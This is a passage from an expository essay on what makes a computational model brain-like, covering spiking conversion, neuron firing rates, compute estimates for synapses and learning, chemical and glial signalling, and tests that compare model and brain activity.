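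Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion*, compare results on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. An earlier method converted a vision transformer that scored 83.60% into a network sending one-bit spikes, which scored 82.79% after 256 steps. Gu and colleagues' method converted a transformer called ViT-B, which scored 82.91%, into a network that scored 82.87% after two steps. A larger network scored 89.63% after conversion. They also converted two Llama 2 language models, whose scores on common-sense tests changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

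These small losses depend on a broad definition of a spike. Gu and colleagues read their spikes from the binary digits of a stored number. To send 1.4, a unit might send a spike worth 1, skip the spike worth 0.5, and send one worth 0.25, for a total of 1.25. In the two-step results, each "spike" is a three-digit binary number, so it can take eight values. With one-digit spikes, ViT-B scored 82.74% in three steps but only 74.00% in one. The description of these tests indicates that the only signals converted to spikes inside each transformer block were two that attention uses, so much of the network may still have been exchanging ordinary numbers.

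Chen and colleagues reached 88.8% on ImageNet in a single time step by letting each unit send a spike with one of many levels, which is in effect a rounded number. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a unit gives the same result as a binary unit running for many steps.

Quick conversions that use only ordinary spikes tend to lose more accuracy. *Efficient ANN-SNN Conversion with Error Compensation Learning* (2025) reports 72.37% accuracy for the network ResNet-34 after 16 steps. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) reports 56.46% for another network, VGG-16, after 16 steps. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, versions of VGG-16 score 71 to 74% before conversion.

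The slower conversions alone show that the requirement is weak. The 256-step network performs nearly the same calculation as the original, and its wiring is no more like a brain's. If the digits of a stored number also count as spikes, any program on a digital computer could pass, since all its signals are zeros and ones. To be useful, the requirement would need every spike from a neuron to have the same size and each time step to represent a definite amount of biological time.

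### Estimating how often neurons fire

Some inhibitory neurons in slices of human cortex can fire more than 300 times a second, but Carlsmith reports that most neurons recorded in living brains fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites experiments in which neurons fired between 0.15 and 16 times a second, with averages of 1.5 to 4.

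Recordings probably exaggerate the average firing rate, because a researcher using an electrode notices a neuron only if it spikes. Suppose nine neurons out of ten fire once every 20 seconds and the tenth fires five times a second. A researcher who finds only the tenth will report an average of five spikes a second, when the true average is about 0.5. The bias may be serious, since by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex could be nearly silent.

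The brain's energy supply gives a separate estimate that doesn't depend on which neurons an electrode happens to find:

average rate = power available for spikes / (number of neurons × energy per spike)

The energy per spike includes the energy used by the spike's effects on other neurons. The power available for spiking is what remains after subtracting the power that cells use at rest.

The neuroscientist Peter Lennie used this approach in 2003 and estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. When he chose every value to underestimate how much energy spikes use, the estimate rose only to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body. The same kind of calculation in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) gives an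 average of about 1 spike a second across the entire brain.

However, the answer depends heavily on how much energy each spike uses. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that firing every neuron in the human cortex once takes 0.38 joules, and that 3.66 watts are available for this. Dividing 3.66 by 0.38 gives 9.6 spikes per neuron per second, 60 times Lennie's main estimate. The paper attributes its high result to more precise measurements of neurons' shapes, which imply that each spike uses less energy.

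Older estimates of the brain's computing power often assumed higher firing rates. Ralph Merkle in 1989 and Carver Mead in 1990 used about 10 spikes a second, and Nick Bostrom used 100 in 1998. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of Lennie's work. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10, and he accepts that 10 is possible.

An average firing rate of 100 spikes per second is very hard to defend. Even with the low energy per spike used in the 2020 calculation, the cortex alone would need 38 watts at that rate. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) cites about 17 watts for the whole brain. But estimates of the energy per spike differ so much that 0.1 to 10 spikes per second seems a fairer range than 0.1 to 1.

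### The same average with different activity

Two groups of neurons can have the same average firing rate without doing the same thing. If every neuron in one group of 100 fires once a second, and in another group of 100 one neuron fires 100 times a second while the rest are silent, both groups average one spike per neuron per second. Timing can also differ when the rates of individual neurons match. A cell that fires ten times in quick succession and then rests for ten seconds has about the same average rate as one that fires steadily once a second.

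A single average firing rate for the whole brain hides differences between cells and between regions. Many cells fire rarely and a few fire often. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* notes that neurons in higher areas of the cortex fire much less than those close to the senses.

An engineer could also cheat to meet a required average firing rate. The converted unit in the earlier example spikes in three steps out of ten, so with 1-millisecond steps it fires 300 times a second, far above any plausible average for the brain. Adding 299 units that never fire would bring the average down to one spike a second without changing how the network works.

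A stricter requirement would compare the whole distribution of rates. Let F(r) be the share of neurons that fire at most r times a second. For each type of neuron, the requirement could be that

|F_model(r) − F_brain(r)| ≤ 0.1

at every rate r. If 90% of the brain's cells of some type fire less than 0.1 times a second, at least 80% of the model's must do so as well. A model in which all of them fire once a second would fail, however well its average matched. The limit of 0.1 is arbitrary, and applying it requires recordings that don't miss the silent cells.

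The average firing rate matters more for computing power than the distribution of rates. If all neurons have the same number of synapses, both groups of 100 produce the same number of synaptic events. But multiplying the average rate by the average number of synapses gives too low an estimate when busy neurons have more synapses than quiet ones. Suppose one neuron has 1,000 output synapses and fires 0.1 times a second, while another has 9,000 and fires 1.9 times. The averages give 10,000 synaptic events a second for the pair, but the two neurons produce 17,200.

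### Counting events or time steps

Most estimates of the brain's synaptic events per second simply multiply the number of synapses by the neurons' average firing rate. With 1e14 synapses and 0.1 spikes a second, the brain has 1e13 synaptic events a second. With 1e15 synapses and one spike a second, it has 1e15 events a second.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse. One FLOP is enough if the spike only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. He guesses that an 8-bit number would be precise enough for this, although a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. One study of synapses found that each could store at least 4.7 bits of information.

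The higher figure, 100 FLOPs per spike, covers processes that a single addition leaves out. A spike doesn't always release neurotransmitter. The chance at a single release site ranges from under 10% to over 90%, so a model may need to draw a random number. The effect on the receiving neuron also rises and fades over many milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, allows 40 FLOPs per spike for these processes, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave a margin. Multiplying the low and high figures by the number of events per second gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission.

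This method spends nothing on a synapse that is waiting for a spike, whereas some simulations update every synapse at every time step. If N is the number of synapses, r the average rate, c the number of FLOPs each time, and Δt the length of a step in seconds, the two budgets are

event-based: N × r × c

time-step: N × c / Δt

The firing rate r appears only in the first. With one FLOP each time and 1-millisecond steps, the budgets are:

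| Average spikes per second | Event-based FLOP/s | Time-step FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| 1 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| 10 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| 100 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |

Choosing between Lennie's figure and the 2020 calculation therefore changes an event-based estimate of computing power 60-fold but doesn't affect a time-step estimate. Updating every synapse every millisecond takes as many updates as an event-based simulation would need if every neuron fired 1,000 times a second.

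The time-step budget depends just as much on the length of the step. Shortening steps from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds would raise it tenfold. With standard numerical methods, some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need steps of 0.001 milliseconds for the neurons to synchronise correctly. Using steps that short for every synapse would require 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. But Chris Eliasmith's spiking models, which recognise digits and predict sequences of them, typically use steps of 1 millisecond.

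Updating every synapse is often unnecessary even when its effect changes continuously. Suppose the current caused by each spike decays with a time constant τ. If all the synapses on a point neuron have the same τ, a program can keep one running total g for the whole neuron:

g(t) = g(t−Δt) × e^(−Δt/τ) + weights of the spikes that have just arrived

The factor e^(−Δt/τ) never changes, so the program calculates it once. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about ten spikes per millisecond. The program needs roughly 11 operations for that millisecond (one multiplication and ten additions) instead of the 10,000 needed to update each synapse separately, and the result is exactly the same.

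The shortcut fails if each synapse has its own state that affects the others in a complicated way, or if a spike's effect depends on the local voltage in a dendrite. In the second case, keeping a separate total for each branch may be enough. For simple synapses, the event-based budget is a better estimate of the computing power a program needs, because a time-step budget mostly counts calculations whose results are already known. Some learning processes may be exceptions, because they can change a synapse between spikes.

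It is harder to limit updates to the moments when spikes arrive for neurons than for synapses, because a program has to check whether each neuron has reached its threshold. A simulation that an IBM team described in 2009 updated its synapses only when spikes arrived but its neurons at every step. With 1e11 neurons and 1-millisecond steps, this approach requires 1e14 neuron updates a second, regardless of the firing rate. If each update takes 13 FLOPs, as in Izhikevich's model, updating the neurons could take more computation than updating the synapses.

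There may be ways to avoid this too. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then compute all its output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar allots 1,200 FLOPs to computing whether a neuron fires, but counts them only when it does. At one spike a second, 1e11 neurons would then need about 1e14 FLOP/s for this.

Replacing spikes with firing rates doesn't necessarily reduce the computing power a simulation needs. A rate can take many values, so each connection needs a multiplication as well as an addition. If a rate-based network with 1e14 connections updates all of them every 10 milliseconds, it needs 2e16 FLOP/s. A spiking network of the same size that averages one spike per neuron per second needs only 1e14 FLOP/s for its synapses, at one FLOP per event. The rate-based network needs less computation only if it updates less than once every two seconds,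 which would be far too slow for most tasks.

### Spiking hardware

Counting events saves computation only if the computer can skip inactive synapses. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 99.9% of 1-millisecond steps, so a conventional processor that multiplies whole tables of numbers will spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero. Neuromorphic chips, which are partly modeled on the nervous system, are designed to compute only when a spike arrives.

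In one test, SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine built from many small processors, spent roughly half its power updating neurons that were mostly silent. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) describes this earlier test, which used 10,000 neurons and 4 million synapses and drew just under 2 watts. Updating one neuron for one millisecond took 100 billionths of a joule, so updating all 10,000 took 1 watt. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* counts the energy for neuron updates separately from the energy for spikes and synaptic events, and from what the machine uses when idle.

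The 2018 comparison ran a model of a small piece of cortex on SpiNNaker and on a conventional computing cluster. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event, and the cluster used 5.8 at its most efficient setting. The spiking hardware therefore had no energy advantage in that test, although SpiNNaker had used only about 0.02 microjoules per event in an earlier test with a different network. These results are several years old and are weak evidence about newer chips.

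The brain is far more efficient than either. If it uses 10 watts for 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events a second, each event takes at most a trillionth of a joule, at least 20,000 times less than in SpiNNaker's better test. Chirimuuta argues that this efficiency comes from particular properties of living cells, and that engineers probably can't match the brain's abilities with a feasible amount of energy unless they use similar materials. The gap is consistent with her view, but it could also exist because the technology is immature. The gap doesn't directly affect estimates in FLOP/s, because a program needs the same number of operations however much electricity each one takes.

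Her other objection applies to using spikes as a criterion. A spike's effect at a synapse depends on the neurotransmitter and its receptors. She points out that neuromorphic designs count as brain-like only if we ignore this chemistry and treat the electrical pulses as all of the brain's processing.

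## Learning, chemical signals and other mechanisms often left out

A model could have all four features in Carlsmith's example (neuron-like units, a brain-like connectome, binary spikes and realistic firing rates) and still never learn, because none of them requires synaptic weights to change.

Synaptic weights in a real brain change all the time, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. Some changes last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, and others last longer. Neurons also change how readily they fire, and the brain grows new synapses and loses old ones. Molecular machinery inside the cells controls these changes, and biologists don't yet understand much of it.

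The example also leaves out several ways in which cells affect one another. It has no neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of cells. These include many neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that spread through the fluid between cells. It has no glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, such as the star-shaped astrocytes that wrap thin arms around synapses. It also omits gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and ephaptic effects, in which the electric fields of active neurons slightly shift their neighbours' voltage.

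### Removal as a test

A mechanism's presence in every brain isn't enough reason to require it in a simulation, since every brain also has a blood supply. A more useful criterion is the one already suggested for the four features, whether removing the mechanism changes the behaviour or activity that the simulation is supposed to reproduce. If D(T) is the difference that removal makes over a period T, and ε is the largest difference a modeller will accept, the model needs the mechanism when

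D(T) > ε

A model with fixed synaptic weights could go wrong within a tenth of a second. Suppose each spike uses up a fifth of the neurotransmitter that a synapse has ready, and the supply recovers with a time constant of one second. If ten spikes arrive within a tenth of a second, the last has only about a sixth of the effect of the first, but the model would give all ten the same effect.

Other changes take much longer to matter. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Over 18 months, 26% disappeared and 19% formed in one area of the cortex. A model with fixed wiring might therefore stay close to a mouse's brain for a day but not for a year. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves within tens of minutes.

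Whether a simulation needs learning also depends on the task. Someone who already knows how to tie their shoes can do it without learning anything, but a reviewer who spends a week on a scientific paper has to remember on Friday what they read on Monday. Carlsmith argues that learning new tasks is one of the brain's abilities, so an estimate that covers all of them has to include every form of learning. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long they can keep learning, with levels for seconds, days and years. A definition of brain-likeness needs to specify such a duration, because otherwise two people could apply the removal test correctly and disagree about the result.

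Removing a mechanism can also give misleading results. If either of two mechanisms can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the brain doesn't use it. The experiment on the Donkey Kong processor showed that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Even a clear positive result doesn't show how much detail a simulation of the mechanism needs. Dario Amodei stressed to Carlsmith that whether a mechanism matters is a separate question from whether it adds much to the FLOP/s.

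### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Some of the best evidence for including chemical signals comes from the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers know almost completely. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time, every 30 seconds, in the heads of 113 living worms. They recorded the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 met their strict standard for a functional connection, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

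They then simulated the same experiment using the worm's wiring, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on gene expression. Pairs of neurons predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, the predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, meaning they were less accurate than predicting the average response every time. Many pairs with a direct synaptic connection also showed no functional connection.

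One possible explanation is that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues tested this by fitting both to their measurements without allowing any new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

They also tested 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from storage packets called dense-core vesicles. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, which is expected if signals outside the synapses caused part of the original mismatch. In 53 pairs of neurons, or 4% of those with functional connections, the connection was present in normal worms but absent in the mutants. The true share of connections that use signals outside the synapses is probably higher, because the test misses pairs that also communicate through synapses.

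The neuron RID shows what a wiring diagram can miss. It has few outgoing synapses, and the wiring simulation predicted that activating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces.

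The experiment is strong evidence that a model of the worm's activity needs chemical signals, even over seconds. It is weaker evidence that these signals account for most of the mismatch, since predictions from the wiring were also poor for the mutants. The simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong, and the animals were immobilised and carried added genes that made them much less active than normal worms.

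Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where neuropeptide signals could travel. They used gene-expression data to find which neurons express the genes for 92 matched pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. They counted neuron A as connected to neuron B if A makes a peptide, B has its receptor, and the two are close enough for the peptide to spread between them.

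The researchers were unsure how far peptides spread, so they looked at where the receptors are. The main bundle of nerve fibres in the worm's head has four layers. Only neurons in the fourth make a peptide called CAPA-1, but neurons in all four have its receptor. The receptors in the other three layers would be useless if the peptide couldn't cross between layers. Because of this and similar cases, the researchers rejected the most restrictive assumption, that peptides reach only neurons in the same layer.

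Even if peptides stay within one bundle of fibres, the peptide network contains 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. Only about 5% of the pairs with a peptide connection also have a synaptic one. The two CAN neurons have many incoming and outgoing peptide connections but no chemical synapses, so a model based on synapses alone would cut them off.

These are possible connections, not observed signals. A neuron might make a peptide but rarely release it, or the receiving neuron might respond only when the worm is hungry. Randi and colleagues found functional connections of any kind in only 6% of the pairs they tested, so a model required to include the entire peptide network would probably contain many links that have little effect within half a minute.

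### Glia and futile swimming in zebrafish

Glia can also pass the removal test. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) studied young zebrafish in virtual reality. According to the Simons Foundation's *Frustrated Fish Reveal Glia's Computational Role in Motivated Behavior* (2019), the team paralysed the fishes' muscles so that they couldn't move forward. After several seconds of failed attempts to swim, the fish stopped trying for several more seconds before starting again.

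The team recorded from most of the neurons and radial astrocytes, a type of glial cell, in the fish's brain. Neurons that release noradrenaline detected the failed attempts and activated the astrocytes. Calcium built up in the astrocytes until it triggered a response that stopped the swimming. When the researchers made the astrocytes overactive, the fish spent more than half their time passive, whereas normal fish rarely paused, according to Janelia Research Campus, where the team worked.

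In a follow-up, *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) showed how the astrocytes affect neurons. The astrocytes release ATP, a molecule that cells also use to carry energy. Enzymes outside the cells turn it into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. When the researchers added an extra pump to the astrocytes to remove calcium, the fish stayed passive for less time. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced passivity. Neither caffeine nor the drug that blocked the astrocytes' calcium response prevented the burst of vigorous swimming that comes before a fish gives up, so the astrocytes seem to control only the passivity that follows.

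Because several interventions at different points in the chain had the expected effect, this is convincing evidence that a model of the fish needs to represent the astrocytes' role. The model may not need much computation to do it. A single variable c could represent the calcium level:

c(t) = c(t−Δt) × e^(−Δt/τ) + 1 if an attempt to swim has just failed

If τ is 20 seconds and the fish makes one failed attempt a second, c passes the stopping threshold of 5 on the sixth attempt. Without c, the simulated fish would keep swimming indefinitely, but a three-second test would be too short to show the difference.

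Similar signalling occurs in fruit flies. The review *More Than Mortar* reports that astrocytes in fly larvae respond to chemicals related to noradrenaline and then inhibit nearby dopamine neurons. The larvae need this pathway to follow smells and react to a startle normally. It is less clear how much human behaviour depends on astrocytes. Another review, *Insights Into Central Nervous System Glial Cell Formation and Function From Zebrafish*, reports that zebrafish astrocytes, like those of mammals, have a large network of fine branches among the synapses. This makes a similar role in mammals plausible, but the shared anatomy doesn't show whether mammals' behaviour would change without it.

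### How much computing power these signals need

Carlsmith's best guess is that signals other than spikes and ordinary neurotransmitters add little to the FLOP/s required. He compares each mechanism with ordinary signalling by its speed, how precisely it targets individual cells, how often it occurs, and how strong the evidence is that it affects task performance.

In some respects, neuropeptides seem to need little computing power to simulate. They spread by diffusion, their receptors act slowly, and they often affect groups of cells. By one estimate, a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet. But there are many different chemical signals. If a model tracked 100 of them at each of 1e11 neurons and updated each one ten times a second, at one operation per update, it would need 1e14 FLOP/s. That is only 0.1% of a budget of 1e17 FLOP/s, but it is ten times the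 lowest estimate for synaptic transmission. If groups of 1,000 neighbouring neurons could share the same concentrations, the updates would take only 1e11 FLOP/s, so most of the saving comes from the signals being spatially coarse.

For glia, he relies mainly on cell counts and energy use. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, so giving each one as much computing power as a neuron would about double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But astrocytes can be precise enough to detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within about 120 milliseconds.

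Gap junctions don't fit the argument well, because they pass signals between two specific cells in less than a millisecond. Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program can model one as a connection that updates at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, each gap junction would need as many updates as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. If the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 chemical synapses, gap junctions would need more updates than all of them combined once there were more than about 1 to 10 gap junctions per neuron. Barak Pearlmutter expects gap junctions to be easy to model, since they are roughly linear and have no delays, but this reduces the computation per update, not the number of updates. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat their role as minor, and he says he is especially unsure about this case.

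Electric fields would take a lot of computing power to simulate in detail, because a program might have to divide the space between cells into small pieces and calculate the field in each. The best reason to leave them out is that they may not matter. They shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 to reach its threshold. In slices of tissue, fields this weak can still influence when neurons spike, and a wave of activity can cross a cut between two pieces of hippocampus. But a living brain is much noisier than a slice, and nobody has shown that the effect helps an animal do anything.

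### How much computing power learning needs

Carlsmith estimates the computing power for learning separately, at under 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and regards it as one of the largest uncertainties in his overall estimate. He uses the same 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second as before and allows up to 100 FLOPs for each. The low end applies if learning is so slow that it needs less than one FLOP per event.

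The simplest learning rules are Hebbian, which means that a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on both sides. One version is

Δw = η × a_pre × a_post × R

where Δw is the change in the weight, η sets the speed of learning, a_pre and a_post are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and R is a reward signal, which a neuromodulator could carry. Three multiplications and one addition update the weight, which fits the estimate of 3 to 5 FLOPs that he reports for such rules. He also considers more complicated methods:

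| Learning method | How it works | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | Change weights according to activity on both sides | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update |
| Node perturbation | Makes random changes and keeps those that lead to reward | Less than twice a network that doesn't learn |
| First-order gradient descent | Follows the slope of the error | About twice a network that doesn't learn |
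| Benna and Fusi's model | Gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a model with one variable per synapse |
| Second-order gradient descent | Also uses the curvature of the error | Far more, and rising steeply with network size |

Nobody knows which of these learning methods, if any, the brain uses. Paul Christiano thinks it extremely implausible that the brain uses a second-order method. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, doubts that it relies on node perturbation, because people learn from less data than that method would need. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to a budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event.

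Energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning adds. Peter Lennie estimated that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning to a simulation of signalling would less than double the computation required. That proportionality is a big assumption, because a process that uses little energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

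The learning budget could be too low if synapses need updating between spikes. Even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and the Hebbian rule above would take about four times as much. A rare change may still depend on variables that keep changing between spikes, such as a record of how recently each neuron fired. If that record fades at a fixed rate, a program can skip the steps in between and calculate its value when the next spike arrives, but it can't do this if many molecules in the synapse interact in complicated ways. Upinder Bhalla, who studies the chemistry of synapses, suggests that each neuron performs about a million chemical "computations" a second. At one FLOP each, that is 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the top of the range.

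Konrad Kording suggests that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, which could also raise the figure because it has far more ion channels than synapses. Eve Marder points out that slow and fast processes in the nervous system interact, so a modeller can't always simulate the slow ones separately at a lower rate. Simple learning rules also tend to overwrite old memories with new ones. Benna and Fusi designed their model to reduce this problem, and other models may need even more variables.

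Carlsmith doesn't accept ignorance about learning as a reason, by itself, to expect a much larger computing requirement. That is fair for a best guess, but ignorance supports a wide range of estimates more than a low one. The case that 100 FLOPs per event is enough depends on known learning models, none of which yet learns as the brain does.

### Starting simple or starting with full detail

Researchers disagree about how to find the necessary mechanisms. Some start with a simple model and add whatever it turns out to need. Anthony Zador, for example, believes that integrate-and-fire neurons or something similar are adequate, and most modellers work with relatively simple units. Others start with as much detail as possible and remove whatever makes no difference. De Schutter favours exploring the brain's mechanisms first, because that may show what modellers can safely simplify. He says that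 many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and survive as "the way we do things".

Both sides appeal to evolution. Two experts told Carlsmith that early neurons probably did something simple, and that evolution is more likely to have recombined them than to have added complex computation inside each cell. De Schutter replies that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. Neither argument establishes which mechanisms matter.

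Researchers can build and test a simple model now. The main danger is that fitting it to recordings can hide an omission. In the worm, the neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but AFD's neuropeptides make the overall effect excitatory. A modeller could leave out the peptides, give the connection a positive weight and still match the recordings. The model would then fail if the worm released less of the peptides while the glutamate signal stayed the same.

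A detailed model avoids that mistake only if its details are right. Each added mechanism has quantities that researchers must measure. If they guess the values instead, removing the mechanism from the model tests their guesses as much as the biology.

Adding mechanisms to a simple model and removing them from a detailed one can produce different lists of required features for the same brain. Suppose either of two mechanisms, A or B, is enough to keep a circuit stable. A modeller who starts with neither might add A, find that the circuit works, and stop. Another who starts with both might remove A, see no change, and conclude that B is necessary. Both lists work, so the removal test doesn't always identify a single right set of features. A careful test would remove mechanisms in combination as well as one at a time, but 20 mechanisms have about a million combinations.

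Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy for the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would measure the wiring, activity and molecules of the same individual animals, build detailed models, and find out which factors a faithful emulation needs. The results would guide simpler models of mammals, for which nobody can collect such complete data.

The removal test is practical in small animals, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Randi and colleagues note that signalling by diffusion may suit the worm because it is so small, and that neuropeptides might act more slowly or weakly across a larger brain. The test could therefore give different results for the same mechanism in a worm and a human.

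Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in these animals' brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and whole-brain recordings last minutes to hours. Recordings that short could help identify which mechanisms a model needs to behave like a fish for an hour, but not which forms of plasticity it needs to do so for a week.

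## Measuring likeness by comparing activity and behaviour

The requirements so far all name something a model must contain, such as spikes, wiring or chemical signals. A definition can instead require the model's activity or behaviour to match a brain's within a measured margin, whatever parts the model has. There is then no need to decide in advance whether to require astrocytes, because a model that needs them and lacks them should produce the wrong activity.

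The two kinds of definition can rank the same models differently. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that spiking networks often predict neural recordings less well than ordinary artificial networks, even though their parts are more brain-like.

### Regression and similarity patterns

Nobody knows in advance which unit of an artificial network, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Regression gets around this by predicting each neuron from a weighted mixture of all the units. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to the network. If x_k(s) is the activity of unit k when the image is s, the predicted response of neuron n is

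ŷ_n(s) = b_n1 x_1(s) + b_n2 x_2(s) + … + c_n

A program fits the weights b and the constant c to the neuron's responses to some of the images, then predicts the responses to images it hasn't used. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, or the share of the variation in the recorded responses that the predictions explain. With thousands of units, some set of weights will fit almost any responses by chance, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

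In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) scored 47 vision networks this way against functional MRI scans of ten people watching three-second videos. They fitted the weights on 1,000 videos and tested them on 102 others. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen rather than spikes, and each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the resulting patterns of activity are, usually as one minus their correlation. They do this for the brain and for the network, then correlate the two lists of differences. In an invented example, the brain's differences are 0.2 for a face and a dog, 0.9 for a face and a chair, and 0.7 for a dog and a chair. The network's are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.75. The lists correlate at about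 0.98, a very high score. The 102 test videos give 5,151 such pairs.

### How noise limits a score

A neuron doesn't respond identically when the same image appears twice, so even a perfect model can't predict every response. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron's true responses to different images have a variance of 1 and that noise adds another 1 on each presentation. Responses to two presentations of the same images then correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If a model predicts the true responses exactly, its predictions correlate with the responses to a single presentation at √0.5, or about 0.71. This upper limit is called the noise ceiling. Averaging the responses over ten presentations cuts the noise variance to 0.1 and raises the ceiling to about 0.95.

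Feather and colleagues correct for noise by dividing:

corrected score = raw score / √(reliability of predictions × reliability of recordings)

The reliability of the recordings is the correlation between one half of the trials and the other. The predictions have their own reliability, because fitting the weights to different halves of the data gives slightly different predictions. If the raw score is 0.42 and the two reliabilities are 0.98 and 0.5, the corrected score is 0.42/√(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.60. The full correction also raises both reliabilities a little, since each is calculated from only half the trials. The derivation assumes well-behaved noise and fairly consistent neurons, so a corrected score means little for a neuron whose responses vary greatly between repeats of the same stimulus.

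### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Even without noise, one monkey's brain doesn't perfectly predict another's. Feather and colleagues therefore propose for activity the kind of tolerance suggested earlier for connectomes: a model should resemble brains as closely as brains of the same species resemble each other. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test. If d is a distance, such as one minus the corrected score, the criterion is roughly

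average d(model, animal i) ≤ average d(animal i, animal j)

where i and j are different animals.

The formal version compares the two full sets of distances. A model passes if its distances aren't systematically larger and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets. A model of a whole organism must pass on both activity and behaviour, though most researchers test one brain area at a time.

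Here is an example with three monkeys and two models, again with invented numbers:

| Comparison | Corrected scores | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each monkey with each other monkey | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Model 1 with each monkey | 0.60, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 with each monkey | 0.79, 0.74, 0.75 | 0.24 |

Model 2 passes, although its scores are well below 1. Model 1 fails on its average distance. No model could fail the statistical test at the usual threshold of 0.05, because with three distances in each set, a two-sided test that compares their ranks can't produce a p-value below 0.1.

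Poor data also make the test easier to pass. Recording too few neurons or showing too few stimuli lowers the similarity scores between animals, so more models can reach them. Feather and colleagues regard this as a fault of the data rather than the test. They recommend checking whether the scores between animals rise as the dataset grows, and collecting more data if they do.

A model can even predict an animal's recordings better than another animal does. The model may resemble an average brain more than any individual does, and its activity needn't contain noise. For the noisy neuron above, a second animal with identical true responses and equally noisy recordings predicts the first with a correlation of 0.50 if noise isn't corrected for. A noise-free model that correlates at only 0.75 with the true responses scores 0.53.

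Users of the test choose d themselves, so a claim that a model has passed has no definite meaning until someone names the measure, the brain area and the dataset.

### Scores for models of vision

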